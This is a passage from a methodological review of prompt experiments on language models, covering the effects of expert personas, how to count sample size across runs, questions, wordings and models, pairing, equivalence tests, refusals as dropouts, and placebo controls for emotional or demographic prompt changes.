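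Some personas clearly lower accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on the MMLU exam benchmark fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall, but this is a guess. Across studies, the results range from small gains to losses of several points, and they do not support a general accuracy benefit. The evidence comes mostly from open models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, but stronger models have less room to improve on these tests.

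### What personas do change

The evidence supports the second claim much better. Hu and colleagues also gave models a "Safety Monitor" persona and tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get models to produce harmful content. The refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, a large increase. But a refusal rate on attacks can't show whether the models got better at recognizing harm or just refused more requests of every kind.

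On open-ended questions, an LLM judge scored the expert personas higher in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from text, and lower in coding, mathematics and the humanities. The differences were at most 0.65 points on a ten-point scale, and each category's figure is unreliable because the benchmark has only ten questions per category.

Hu and colleagues used a persona drawn at random from their set as a placebo. In an ordinary chat model, the persona of an expert in the subject being tested generally scored higher than the random persona. In two models trained to reason at length, every persona raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, which the researchers attribute to the extra text. The matching expert did almost no better than the random persona in those models.

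In November 2026, Ji, Lee and colleagues published the most detailed test on recent commercial models, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each without the role. One pair differs only in the words "as a data scientist". Both versions contained the same checkable instructions, such as using exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. An LLM judge scored the answers against a checklist written from the version without the role, so the checklist didn't favor answers that sounded like the role.

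| Model | Change in expert depth (points) | Change in following exact instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (four sizes) | +18.5 to +19.8 | −24.5 to −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

"Expert depth" here means things like setting priorities and handling trade-offs and unusual cases. In the data scientist example, the answer with the role included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous for patients with brain injuries. The answer without the role described a generic prediction program.

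The gain in depth is more credible than the one in *ExpertPrompting* because it remained after adjusting for length and changing the judge. Three people who scored 100 pairs without knowing which arm each answer came from also agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another. The loss is even more certain, since a program checked whether answers followed the exact instructions and the loss appeared in all eight models. Longer answers don't explain it. But Ji and colleagues had no placebo persona, so an irrelevant role might have caused just as large a loss.

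Persona answers also contained slightly more unsupported specifics in most models. This difference disappeared after adjustment for length, which suggests that persona answers contained more of them because they were longer. In the largest Qwen model, the most common unsupported specifics were statistics and the names of people or institutions.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar split. Personas had large effects on instruction following at every model size, but their effects on reasoning and mathematics shrank almost to noise in the 14-billion-parameter model. The paper measures the size of each change but not its direction, so it can show that reasoning became less sensitive to personas, but not whether the personas helped.

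### Playing a person

A model that stands in faithfully for a person has to reproduce the gaps in that person's knowledge as well as the knowledge itself. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found some sign of this with personas that ranged from "uneducated" to graduate level. With the largest Llama and Gemma models, scores roughly followed the persona's level of education on 51% to 88% of tasks. This was measured by rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between levels. Each step up in education added only about 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points from no education to a graduate degree. Real people with those levels of education would differ far more on a test of college physics.

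Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, tested this directly with 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, the British exams taken at about 18. They told three small reasoning models to act as anyone from a kindergartener to a university teacher. Overall accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the score with no role. On questions above the level of the assigned role, the models still got 81% to 90% right, although an LLM judge found that they often sounded like the role. The university teacher role didn't improve exam scores, which also bears on the accuracy claim.

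Telling the models to reply "idk" to questions beyond the role's level cut accuracy on those questions to 37% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, but hardly changed it for the third model, OLMo. Sarapat and colleagues got OLMo down to 25% by also writing the start of its reply, but it then got only 51% of the questions within its role's level right. Even where the "idk" instruction works, a model playing a child declines to answer questions that a real child would often try, making the mistakes a child makes.

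Personas make more sense for opinions and judgments than for exams, because opinions and judgments can depend on who is asked. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) compared the answers of models playing members of six demographic groups with the answers of people from those groups, on commonsense questions and the sentiment of short texts. The personas brought no significant benefit, but this is weak evidence that they fail, since the groups may hardly differ on such questions. On labeling hate speech, 11 of 21 personas significantly improved one model's labels, while 16 of 21 made another model's labels worse.

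A persona can also change answers that it should leave alone, much as a drug has side effects. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, described a user as liking or disliking risk and then had models choose between a bright tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. Changing the user's attitude to risk changed the choice of color. When the prompt says nothing about color, this could be a sensible guess about what risk-takers like, so the researchers added a sentence saying that the user had no color preference. A model could still favor tangerine, but it should do so equally for both kinds of user.

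Ren and colleagues counted a case as a failure if the probability of choosing an option differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two users. Across five open models and 477 test cases, which also covered patience and sound preferences, 38% to 76% of cases failed. When the prompt instead stated a definite preference, such as for muted colors, at most 3.6% failed. They call this difference the neutrality gap. The 477 cases reuse only 40 basic questions, but the failure rate was at least as high (51% to 81%) on 160 newly written ones.

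Side effects of this kind can distort the result a researcher is trying to measure. In a simulated choice between two investment funds, Ren and colleagues labeled one brochure as vivid and the other as muted, and told the models that the colors were random and the user didn't care about them. A taste for risk raised the probability of choosing the riskier fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid label, and by 69.5 points when the labels were swapped. Three of the five models accounted for the gap, and the other two showed almost none.

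The problem would not have shown up in a manipulation check, a common way to measure whether a treatment produced the intended state. Here, the check means asking the model what the user's color preference is, and two of the models with large gaps correctly reported "none" at least 97% of the time.

Ren and colleagues traced most of the unwanted influence to the moment when the model compares the options and draws on the description of the user's attitude to risk. They could block that influence by disabling some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Disabling the 20% of relevant heads that contributed most cut the average shift in unrelated choices from 33 points to 10, but it also removed about half of the intended effect on risky choices. No level of blocking eliminated the unwanted influence while preserving the intended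 effect in all five models.

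## Sample size when one model gives all the answers

Ren and colleagues looked for side effects of personas in 477 cases, but those cases reuse 40 basic questions, and only five models answered them. The sample size is 477, 40 or five, depending on the conclusion a reader draws. Extra answers from a model cost very little, so a small experiment on prompts can easily look like a very large trial.

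Suppose a researcher sends a model one exam question 2,000 times, and the model gets it right 62% of the time in the 1,000 prompts that end with "This is very important to my career" and 55% of the time in the 1,000 that don't. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the sentence affects how this model answers this question. The experiment provides no information about the sentence's effect on other questions, just as a doctor who measures one patient's blood pressure 1,000 times still has a sample of one patient. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research on language models, lists almost the same case as a statistical error: analyzing 1,000 outputs as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

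### Four kinds of repetition

A researcher can repeat a prompt experiment with more runs, questions, wordings or models, and each supports a different conclusion.

| What the researcher adds | What becomes more certain |
|---|---|
| Runs of the same prompt | How this wording affects this model on these questions |
| Questions | How this wording affects this model on questions of this kind |
| Wordings of the treatment | Whether the ingredient (an appeal to someone's career, say) has an effect beyond one particular sentence |
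| Models | Whether language models in general respond this way |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as guidance by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The claim "emotional prompts improve reasoning" is about generalized accuracy. With enough runs, the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy almost disappears, but generalized accuracy keeps wider error bars because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the guidance, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

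Test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage tends to get several of them wrong, so the group contains less information than the same number of unrelated questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error three times as large.

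A common formula converts grouped observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample size = observations ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Here, m is the number of observations per group, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the observations in a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, used the formula in a study of whether a string of "no" verdicts earlier in a conversation sways a model's next verdict. Temkit computed 8,387 scores from 84,088 outputs. The scores covered 63 test items, with about 133 per item. The ICC was only 0.066, but with groups that large, the 8,387 scores were equivalent to roughly 870 independent ones.

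Paraphrases of a question also form a group. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, worded each question six ways, and treated the sample size for each trait as 30, not 180. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one unit is a prompt with its paraphrases and all their outputs. Counting outputs separately would have inflated the sample size for one of the paper's measurements more than a hundredfold.

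### Extra runs shrink only one term

The uncertainty in an average effect is roughly a sum with one term for each level. For M models, W wordings of the treatment, Q questions and R runs of every combination,

variance of the estimated effect ≈ V(models)/M + V(wordings)/W + V(questions)/Q + V(runs)/(M × W × Q × R)

Each V is the variance of the effect at that level, and the standard error is the square root of the total. R appears only in the last term, so extra runs don't reduce the other three. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a fuller version with terms for interactions, such as a wording that helps only on some questions.

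Take a study of one model that makes claims only about that model, so that the first term drops out. Suppose that the variance, in squared percentage points, is 4 between wordings, 200 between questions and 600 between runs. With 750 questions, three possible designs compare as follows:

| Design | Outputs per arm | Wordings term | Questions term | Runs term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
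| One wording, one run | 750 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| One wording, 100 runs | 75,000 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 7,500 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.9 |

A hundred runs barely help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having tried only one sentence.

If the researcher wants to know only about that sentence, the wordings term drops out too, and runs become the largest source of noise. This seems to be common, since Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that noise from run to run usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. A few extra runs can therefore help a lot, but further runs soon add little. In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions using assumed variances, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect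 from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, 100 runs lower it only to about 6.7, and infinitely many to about 6.6.

The amount of run-to-run noise also depends on the outcome measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that repeated sampling accounted for 11% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, and the choice of prompt accounted for 36%. For the number of ideas, repeated sampling accounted for 34% and the choice of prompt for 4%. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a quarter of the variance in the usefulness of answers came from differences between repeated draws. Judging by one answer per model identified the same best model for a prompt as averaging the other draws only 69% of the time.

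### Wordings are a sample too

Psycholinguists encountered the problem of wordings decades ago. A researcher who compares people's memory for twenty nouns and twenty verbs can rule out a quirk of those people by testing enough of them, but better memory for the nouns could still be a quirk of those twenty nouns. In a 1973 critique, Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the mistake of concluding from such a result that nouns in general are easier to remember. Recent work on simulated experiments, such as *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), still cites his critique. The remedy is to treat the words as a sample, like the people, and include the differences between words in the error bars.

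Psychotherapy researchers have the same difficulty with therapists. If three therapists deliver a new therapy and three others deliver the old one, researchers can't tell whether the therapy or the therapists made the difference, even if they add more patients. Similarly, a sentence used to convey emotion to a model has its own peculiarities, which could also affect the model's behavior.

Suppose that a researcher writes ten sentences that appeal to someone's career and measures the effect of each on so many questions that the other noise is negligible. The effects, in percentage points, are

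+4, +3, +2, +2, +1, +1, 0, 0, −1, −2.

The mean is +1. Treating the ten sentences as a sample gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +2.3, so the researcher can't tell whether such appeals help on average. A researcher who had written only the first sentence would have found a clear four-point gain and attributed it to emotion.

Real differences between wordings can be as large as the effects that researchers claim for emotional prompts. In Messing's tests on the MMLU exam benchmark, four versions of an ordinary prompt produced accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. Wording explained under 3% of the variance, far less than the choice of questions did, but the 1.4-point spread is still larger than a one-point effect from emotional wording.

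One objection to treating wordings as a sample is that nobody has a list of all emotional sentences to draw from at random. Ten sentences by one author, or from one model, may resemble each other more than they resemble what users write, in which case the confidence interval applies only to sentences like those ten. Treating a wording as fixed is also reasonable when a company is deciding whether to add one particular sentence to its product. Messing samples wordings but treats models as fixed, since researchers usually choose models deliberately. That suits most prompt experiments, because five models, some from the same company, are a poor basis for a claim about language models in general.

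### What pairing buys

If a model is about 80% accurate and the analysis treats the two arms as unrelated, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n)

for n questions per arm. This comes to about 9 points with 150 questions and 4 points with 750. A paired analysis, such as McNemar's test, counts only the questions whose result changes. If 8% of them change from right to wrong or back, and the changes nearly cancel out, the margin is

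1.96 × √(0.08 ÷ n)

or about 2 points with 750 questions. (This is the margin for a claim about one sentence, with the same total of 800 squared points for questions and runs as in the invented example above.)

In the 2024 replication by Vaugrante and colleagues, the smaller Llama 3 gained 8.7 points (13 questions out of 150), but the gain was not significant. The unpaired formula explains why. The reported test statistic implies that the model's accuracy was near 55%, where the margin is about 11 points, compared with 9 points at 80% accuracy.

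A paired test might have given a different answer. A net gain of 13 questions is significant at the 5% level if no more than about 40 of the 150 answers changed between right and wrong. But this was the largest gain among 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so even a significant result would have been weak evidence.

Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how much pairing and repeated runs reduce the difference needed for significance. For a model that solves half the problems, an unpaired comparison with one run needs a difference of about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for pairs of different models. Two prompts for the same model should agree on more questions, so pairing should reduce the needed difference even more.

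Official guidance now covers much of this. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends several runs per question, a power calculation to set the number of questions, and standard errors or confidence intervals on results. It covers tests of what models can do, not how they tend to behave, but the statistics are the same for both. *evalci* (2026) describes standalone software that uses decades-old methods to calculate paired and clustered standard errors from the output of common testing programs. Skipping these steps can make results look more precise than they are. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

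### Showing that an effect is negligible

A researcher who wants to claim that an effect is negligible needs an equivalence test, because a nonsignificant result can't show this. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 2 points, then tests whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss of 2 points or more. They do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

To have an 80% chance of passing this test, a study needs

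n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.08 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,700 paired questions.

The 1.645 comes from testing each side at the 5% level, and the 1.282 comes from 80% power, with the 20% chance of missing equivalence split between the two sides. The calculation assumes that the true effect is exactly zero, that 8% of questions change, that the questions are independent, and that the claim concerns one wording and one model with one run per arm. If the true effect is 1 point, the study needs about 4,900 questions, because the effect is closer to the margin. Without pairing, it needs about 6,900 questions even when the true effect is zero.

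The 8% figure is the assumption most likely to be wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning, with random sampling switched off, and compared a model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. For GPT-4o, the two differed on 3% of grade-school math problems, 10% of harder math problems and 19% of obscure factual questions. For one small model, they differed on 23% of TruthfulQA questions even though overall accuracy stayed the same. If an emotional sentence changed 16% of results, the required number of questions would double to about 3,400.

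Repeated runs can make up for a shortage of questions. With the invented variances used earlier, ten runs per question would reduce the requirement from 1,700 questions to about 560 but increase the outputs needed to 5,600 per arm. Adding new questions is more efficient when they are available.

Researchers must also set the margin before they see the results, as Kaplan did, because almost any null result counts as "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough.

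### What temperature 0 leaves in place

Lowering the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness between runs but adds no new questions or wordings. Vaugrante and colleagues ran their whole replication at temperature 0, but their sample size was still 150 questions per benchmark.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and illustrates why with true-or-false questions. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run at temperature 1 is also 1/4, because run-to-run noise adds 1/6, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce it. Averaging many runs at temperature 1 brings the total down toward 1/12, while repeating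 identical answers at temperature 0 leaves it at 1/4. Results at temperature 0 also describe a different setting from the one most people use.

A model on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can change the last digits. When two candidate words are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation hardly affects words with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A treatment can also have the most effect on close calls. Temkit found that earlier verdicts had about twice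 as much influence on items where the model's answers already varied.

Estimates of how much results vary between runs differ widely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy can fluctuate by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0, while *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs of GPT-5, a model that doesn't let users set the temperature. A researcher can measure this noise with what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model under the same conditions. In a prompt experiment, that means running the control arm twice. Any difference between the two control runs is noise, so noise is enough to explain a treatment effect of the same size.

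### Refusals and unreadable answers as dropouts

Some patients leave a trial before it ends, often because the treatment made them ill or didn't help. Leaving them out of the analysis makes the treatment look better than it is. Researchers therefore use intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished the treatment. In a prompt experiment, every question sent to the model likewise counts in its arm, even if the model refused to answer or a program couldn't read the reply.

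Suppose that a model answers 200 questions with a plain prompt and the same 200 after a distressing story:

| | Plain prompt | Distressing story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 150 | |
| Wrong | 40 | 30 | |
| Refused | 0 | 20 | |
| Accuracy with refusals left out | 80% | 83.3% | +3.3 points |
| Accuracy if all refusals count as wrong | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Accuracy if all refusals count as right | 80% | 85% | +5 points |

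Leaving out the refusals makes the story look helpful. Counting them as failures, which they are for a user who needs an answer, gives a loss of 5 points. If the researcher instead wants to know how well the model would have done had it answered every question, the last two rows are worst-case bounds. The true effect could be anywhere between them, so the experiment can't show whether the story helps or harms.

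Temkit calculated such bounds for real data. The program that read the models' verdicts failed on 7% of outputs, mostly from two of the twelve models. Excluding those outputs gave an estimated effect of 0.17 standard deviations, but with the missing verdicts included, it could have been as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.32. An earlier version of the program had recognized "no" more readily than "yes", and correcting this raised the estimate from 0.14 to 0.17 in the data collected by then.

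*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, leaves out refusals and checks the result by replacing each missing answer with the most common answer to that item. This is a milder check than worst-case bounds because it assumes the missing answers would have resembled the others. Refusals can depend heavily on experimental conditions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused none of 480 prompts about veterinary dilemmas when it had a fixed budget for reasoning, but refused between 471 and 479 of them under two other settings.

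The guidance medical reviewers use to judge risk of bias, reproduced in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), accepts data from 95%, or even 90%, of patients as sufficient for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. That is too lenient for prompt experiments that look for effects of one or two percentage points, because if 5% of answers are missing from each arm, the worst-case bounds on the effect are 10 points apart.

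In model experiments, researchers can often recover missing data, for example by reading garbled answers by hand. Resending refused prompts until the model answers is riskier. It gives extra attempts to whichever arm had more refusals, and it hides the refusals, which may be the treatment's main effect.

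## Placebo texts and active controls

With enough questions, wordings and runs, a researcher can show that adding an emotional sentence changes a model's accuracy, but a comparison with the bare prompt can't show that emotion is the cause. Adding "This is very important to my career" after an exam question makes the prompt longer, puts seven words between the question and the answer, introduces a first-person speaker and new vocabulary, and makes the test item read more like a message. Any of these differences could affect the answer.

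Treatment variation irrelevance is epidemiologists' term for the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same effect. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that when this assumption fails, one person can have several possible outcomes under what looks like a single treatment, and the treatment has no single effect to estimate. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding." Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some use a bottle or supplement the milk. The effect on a baby's weight at three months depends on which of these the researcher means.

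Emotion can be added to a prompt in many different wordings, and each wording is a different version of the treatment. Researchers can limit their claim to the exact sentence they tested, or they can test many wordings. They can also measure how much of the effect any change in wording would have produced.

### Changing a patient's gender

Yang, Levy and colleagues took the last approach in *Compared to What?*, published in May 2026. They started with 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, after removing questions where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They swapped all the gendered words, such as "he" for "she", and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. From this result alone, a researcher might report that gender affects the model's diagnosis for one patient in seven.

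But they also had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence in each original question without changing its meaning. The model changed its answer on 14.1% of these questions. The difference between the two rates was about seven questions and was not significant (p = .27). Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender could therefore be sensitivity to wording in general.

By contrast, a larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a significant difference (p = .038). Gender seemed to affect this model's answers, but the difference was only 1.4 percentage points, about a fifth of the 7.4% measured without the control.

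### Matching the size of the change

The paraphrase baseline is the rate at which answers change under harmless rewording. It depends on how much of the text the paraphrase alters. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at several levels, changing from 5% to 60% of the tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes). They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. Its answer changed for 6% of patients at the lowest level and 14% at the highest.

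They therefore matched each paraphrase to the treatment it was meant to control for. They calculated the share of tokens that the treatment changed in a prompt. They then asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point, allowing up to 50 attempts. In one message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matched paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

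A simpler control is to put a fixed, irrelevant sentence before every prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." Because its length never varies, it makes treatments that change a lot of text look more powerful than they are. For example, one treatment added exclamations and words such as "really" and "very" throughout the patient descriptions. On the question about managing at home, this changed the smaller Llama model's answers 26 percentage points more often than the family-member sentence did, but only 17 points more often than a matched paraphrase.

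The weakest baseline is to sample the answer repeatedly without changing the prompt. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 0.7 and found that 14 of 24 combinations of treatment, question and model produced more change than resampling did. Twelve of those 14 were not significant when compared with the matched paraphrase, though the two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the drop. Resampling measures how much the output varies by chance, but not how much a trivial edit to the prompt would change it. Running the control arm twice has the same limitation.

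### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Write P for the probabilities with the original prompt, Q for those with the edited prompt, and M for the average of the two. Then

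JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. For the drop from 95% to 85%, M is 90% "yes" and 10% "no", so the divergence is

½ [0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10)] + ½ [0.85 log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.10)] ≈ 0.021.

Suppose that a paraphrase of the same prompt lowers "yes" only to 92%. Its divergence is about 0.003, so the treatment exceeds the paraphrase by 0.018 on this prompt. The researcher calculates this difference for every prompt and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average is above zero. If five prompts gave differences of

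+0.018, −0.012, +0.004, −0.009, +0.002,

the average would be 0.0006 with a standard error of about 0.005. The treatment would have done no more than the paraphrase, despite its large effect on the first prompt.

In simulations, this test detected moderate effects that counting changed answers almost always missed. But it requires the model's probabilities, which are not available for some commercial models, including Claude.

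The divergence also ignores the direction of a change, which matters for claims about emotional prompts. Suppose an emotional sentence raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point on every question, while paraphrases raise or lower it by five points at random. The paraphrases have the larger divergence, so the emotional sentence fails the test even though it improves accuracy and the paraphrases, on average, don't. To test whether emotion helps, a researcher should compare the average change in accuracy from the emotional sentence with the average change from the control text.

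### Three published findings, tested again

Yang and colleagues reanalyzed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. The reanalysis covered two Llama models, three yes-or-no decisions and four changes to the descriptions: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding colorful language. It used five statistical measures, for a total of 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only five tests showed a significant difference from the matched paraphrase, all of them for colorful language with the smaller model.

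Because the test found so little, the researchers ran a positive control to check that it could detect an effect at all. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time after the swap, but hardly ever after a paraphrase. The method can therefore detect a very large effect, but with 100 descriptions it could still miss a modest one.

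On DiscrimEval, a benchmark for discrimination in decisions about people, changing the race of the person in a scenario from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. But none of the 14 changes of gender, race or age had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase in either model.

This null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests did not account for the direction of the changes. Every change of race or gender moved the average toward "yes" in both models. Random rewordings should raise the odds of "yes" in some scenarios and lower them in others, leaving an average change near zero. The models may therefore have had a consistent preference, even if its effect in any one scenario was no larger than that of rewording.

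Yang and colleagues did test the direction of the effect on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the effect was still clear when compared with both the paraphrase and a fixed sentence. A drop of that size would lower a 50% probability to 38%, but the models' probabilities were rarely that close to even. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. This test also used about 45 times as many texts as MedPerturb, so the clear result may reflect greater statistical power as well as a stronger bias.

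### A ladder of controls for an emotional sentence

How well a treatment appears to work can depend on the control it is compared with. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarizes a review of psychotherapy trials for depression, in which the benefit looked largest against a waiting list or usual care, moderate against no treatment or a placebo, and smallest against an active control. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* cites researchers who compared 123 depression trials and concluded that different control conditions shouldn't be grouped together.

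To test an emotional sentence, a researcher can build a similar series of control texts, each with more in common with the treatment than the last. In the invented scores here, the model answers 79% of questions correctly when the prompt includes "This is very important to my career."

| Control text | What it shares with the career sentence | Accuracy (%) | Advantage of the career sentence (points) |
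|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the question | 75 | +4 |
| "The library closes at six." | An extra sentence | 76 | +3 |
| "This is a question from my course." | Length, form and a first-person speaker | 77 | +2 |
| "I am very upset about my neighbor." | Length, a first-person speaker and emotion | 77 | +2 |
| "Please check this answer carefully before replying." | Length and a request for care | 79 | 0 |

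The four-point advantage over the bare question is the practical benefit of adding the career sentence. Comparing the career sentence with the library sentence removes the effect of adding any text. The course sentence also controls for length and form, so the remaining two points must come from the content: the stakes, the emotion or the implied request to be careful. The neighbor sentence tests whether emotion unrelated to the task also helps. In this example it doesn't, since the neighbor sentence does no better than the course sentence.

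The request for care produces as large a gain as the career sentence, without mentioning feelings or a career. The simplest explanation is that the model responds to both as instructions to be careful. But the two sentences could work in different ways and produce the same gain. Adding an arm with both sentences would help distinguish these explanations, as long as its control has two sentences too. Each type of text also needs several wordings.

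Most prompt studies use the weakest control, a prompt with no added text. For example, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* compares its emotional prefixes with questions that have no prefix. Persona research that tests irrelevant names and favorite colors is among the few exceptions with a stronger control.

Matching a control prompt to the treatment prompt on length alone isn't enough. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) compared 20 emotional prompts with 20 neutral ones, averaging 457 and 453 tokens, and concluded that length couldn't explain any differences in how two Llama models processed them. However, the emotional prompts were crisis stories addressed to "you", while the neutral ones were impersonal passages on subjects such as geology and household appliances, so the two sets also differed in topic, style and grammatical person. A second-person story about an uneventful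 afternoon would have been a better control.

### A placeholder reminder

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used a closer control to study how models infer patterns that aren't there. They gave models 26 statements about one group of animals and 13 about another, then asked them to choose a teammate. In both groups, nine out of every 13 statements described good behavior, so the statements gave no reason to prefer either group. Llama chose from the group with fewer statements only 17% of the time. A reminder to compare proportions raised this rate to 25% for Llama, from 11% to 24% for Gemma, and from 28% to 50% for a DeepSeek model.

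The researchers wrote a placeholder of about the same length to check whether any reminder would have had the same effect. It contained only instructions to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. The researchers report how the placeholder changed activity inside the models, but not how it changed the models' choices, so some of the improvement in those choices could come from any reminder.

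The internal comparison used a related task, in which the models rated how likely it was that two events were connected, such as a flurry of emails between a boss and a coworker and a missed promotion. Only the real reminder greatly increased activity associated with analysis and causal reasoning. But the reminder told the model to "weigh evidence for and against" a connection, while the placeholder, which told it to read carefully and follow the rating scale, contained much less analytical language. The measurement included activity produced by the prompt's own words, so the increase may partly reflect this difference in wording. A closer control would use the same language for an unrelated purpose, such as weighing the evidence for and against a spelling.

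### Is any text inert?

A skeptic can object that the search for a proper placebo is hopeless because every text affects a model. A paraphrase can remove the feature being tested or add another one. In the sneezing example, the patient's message ended with "Should I be worried?!" The paraphrase written to match the colorful version asked, "should I be worried or consider this urgent?" It dropped the exclamation mark and introduced urgency, even though the experiment was about how urgently patients need care.

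Such slips are common. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models and found the quality inconsistent. Automatic filters caught some of the failures, but human reviewers accepted only 43% of the paraphrases that passed the filters when the task was to switch between active and passive voice. Different kinds of paraphrase also affected the nine audited models unevenly, so even a good paraphrase may not be neutral.

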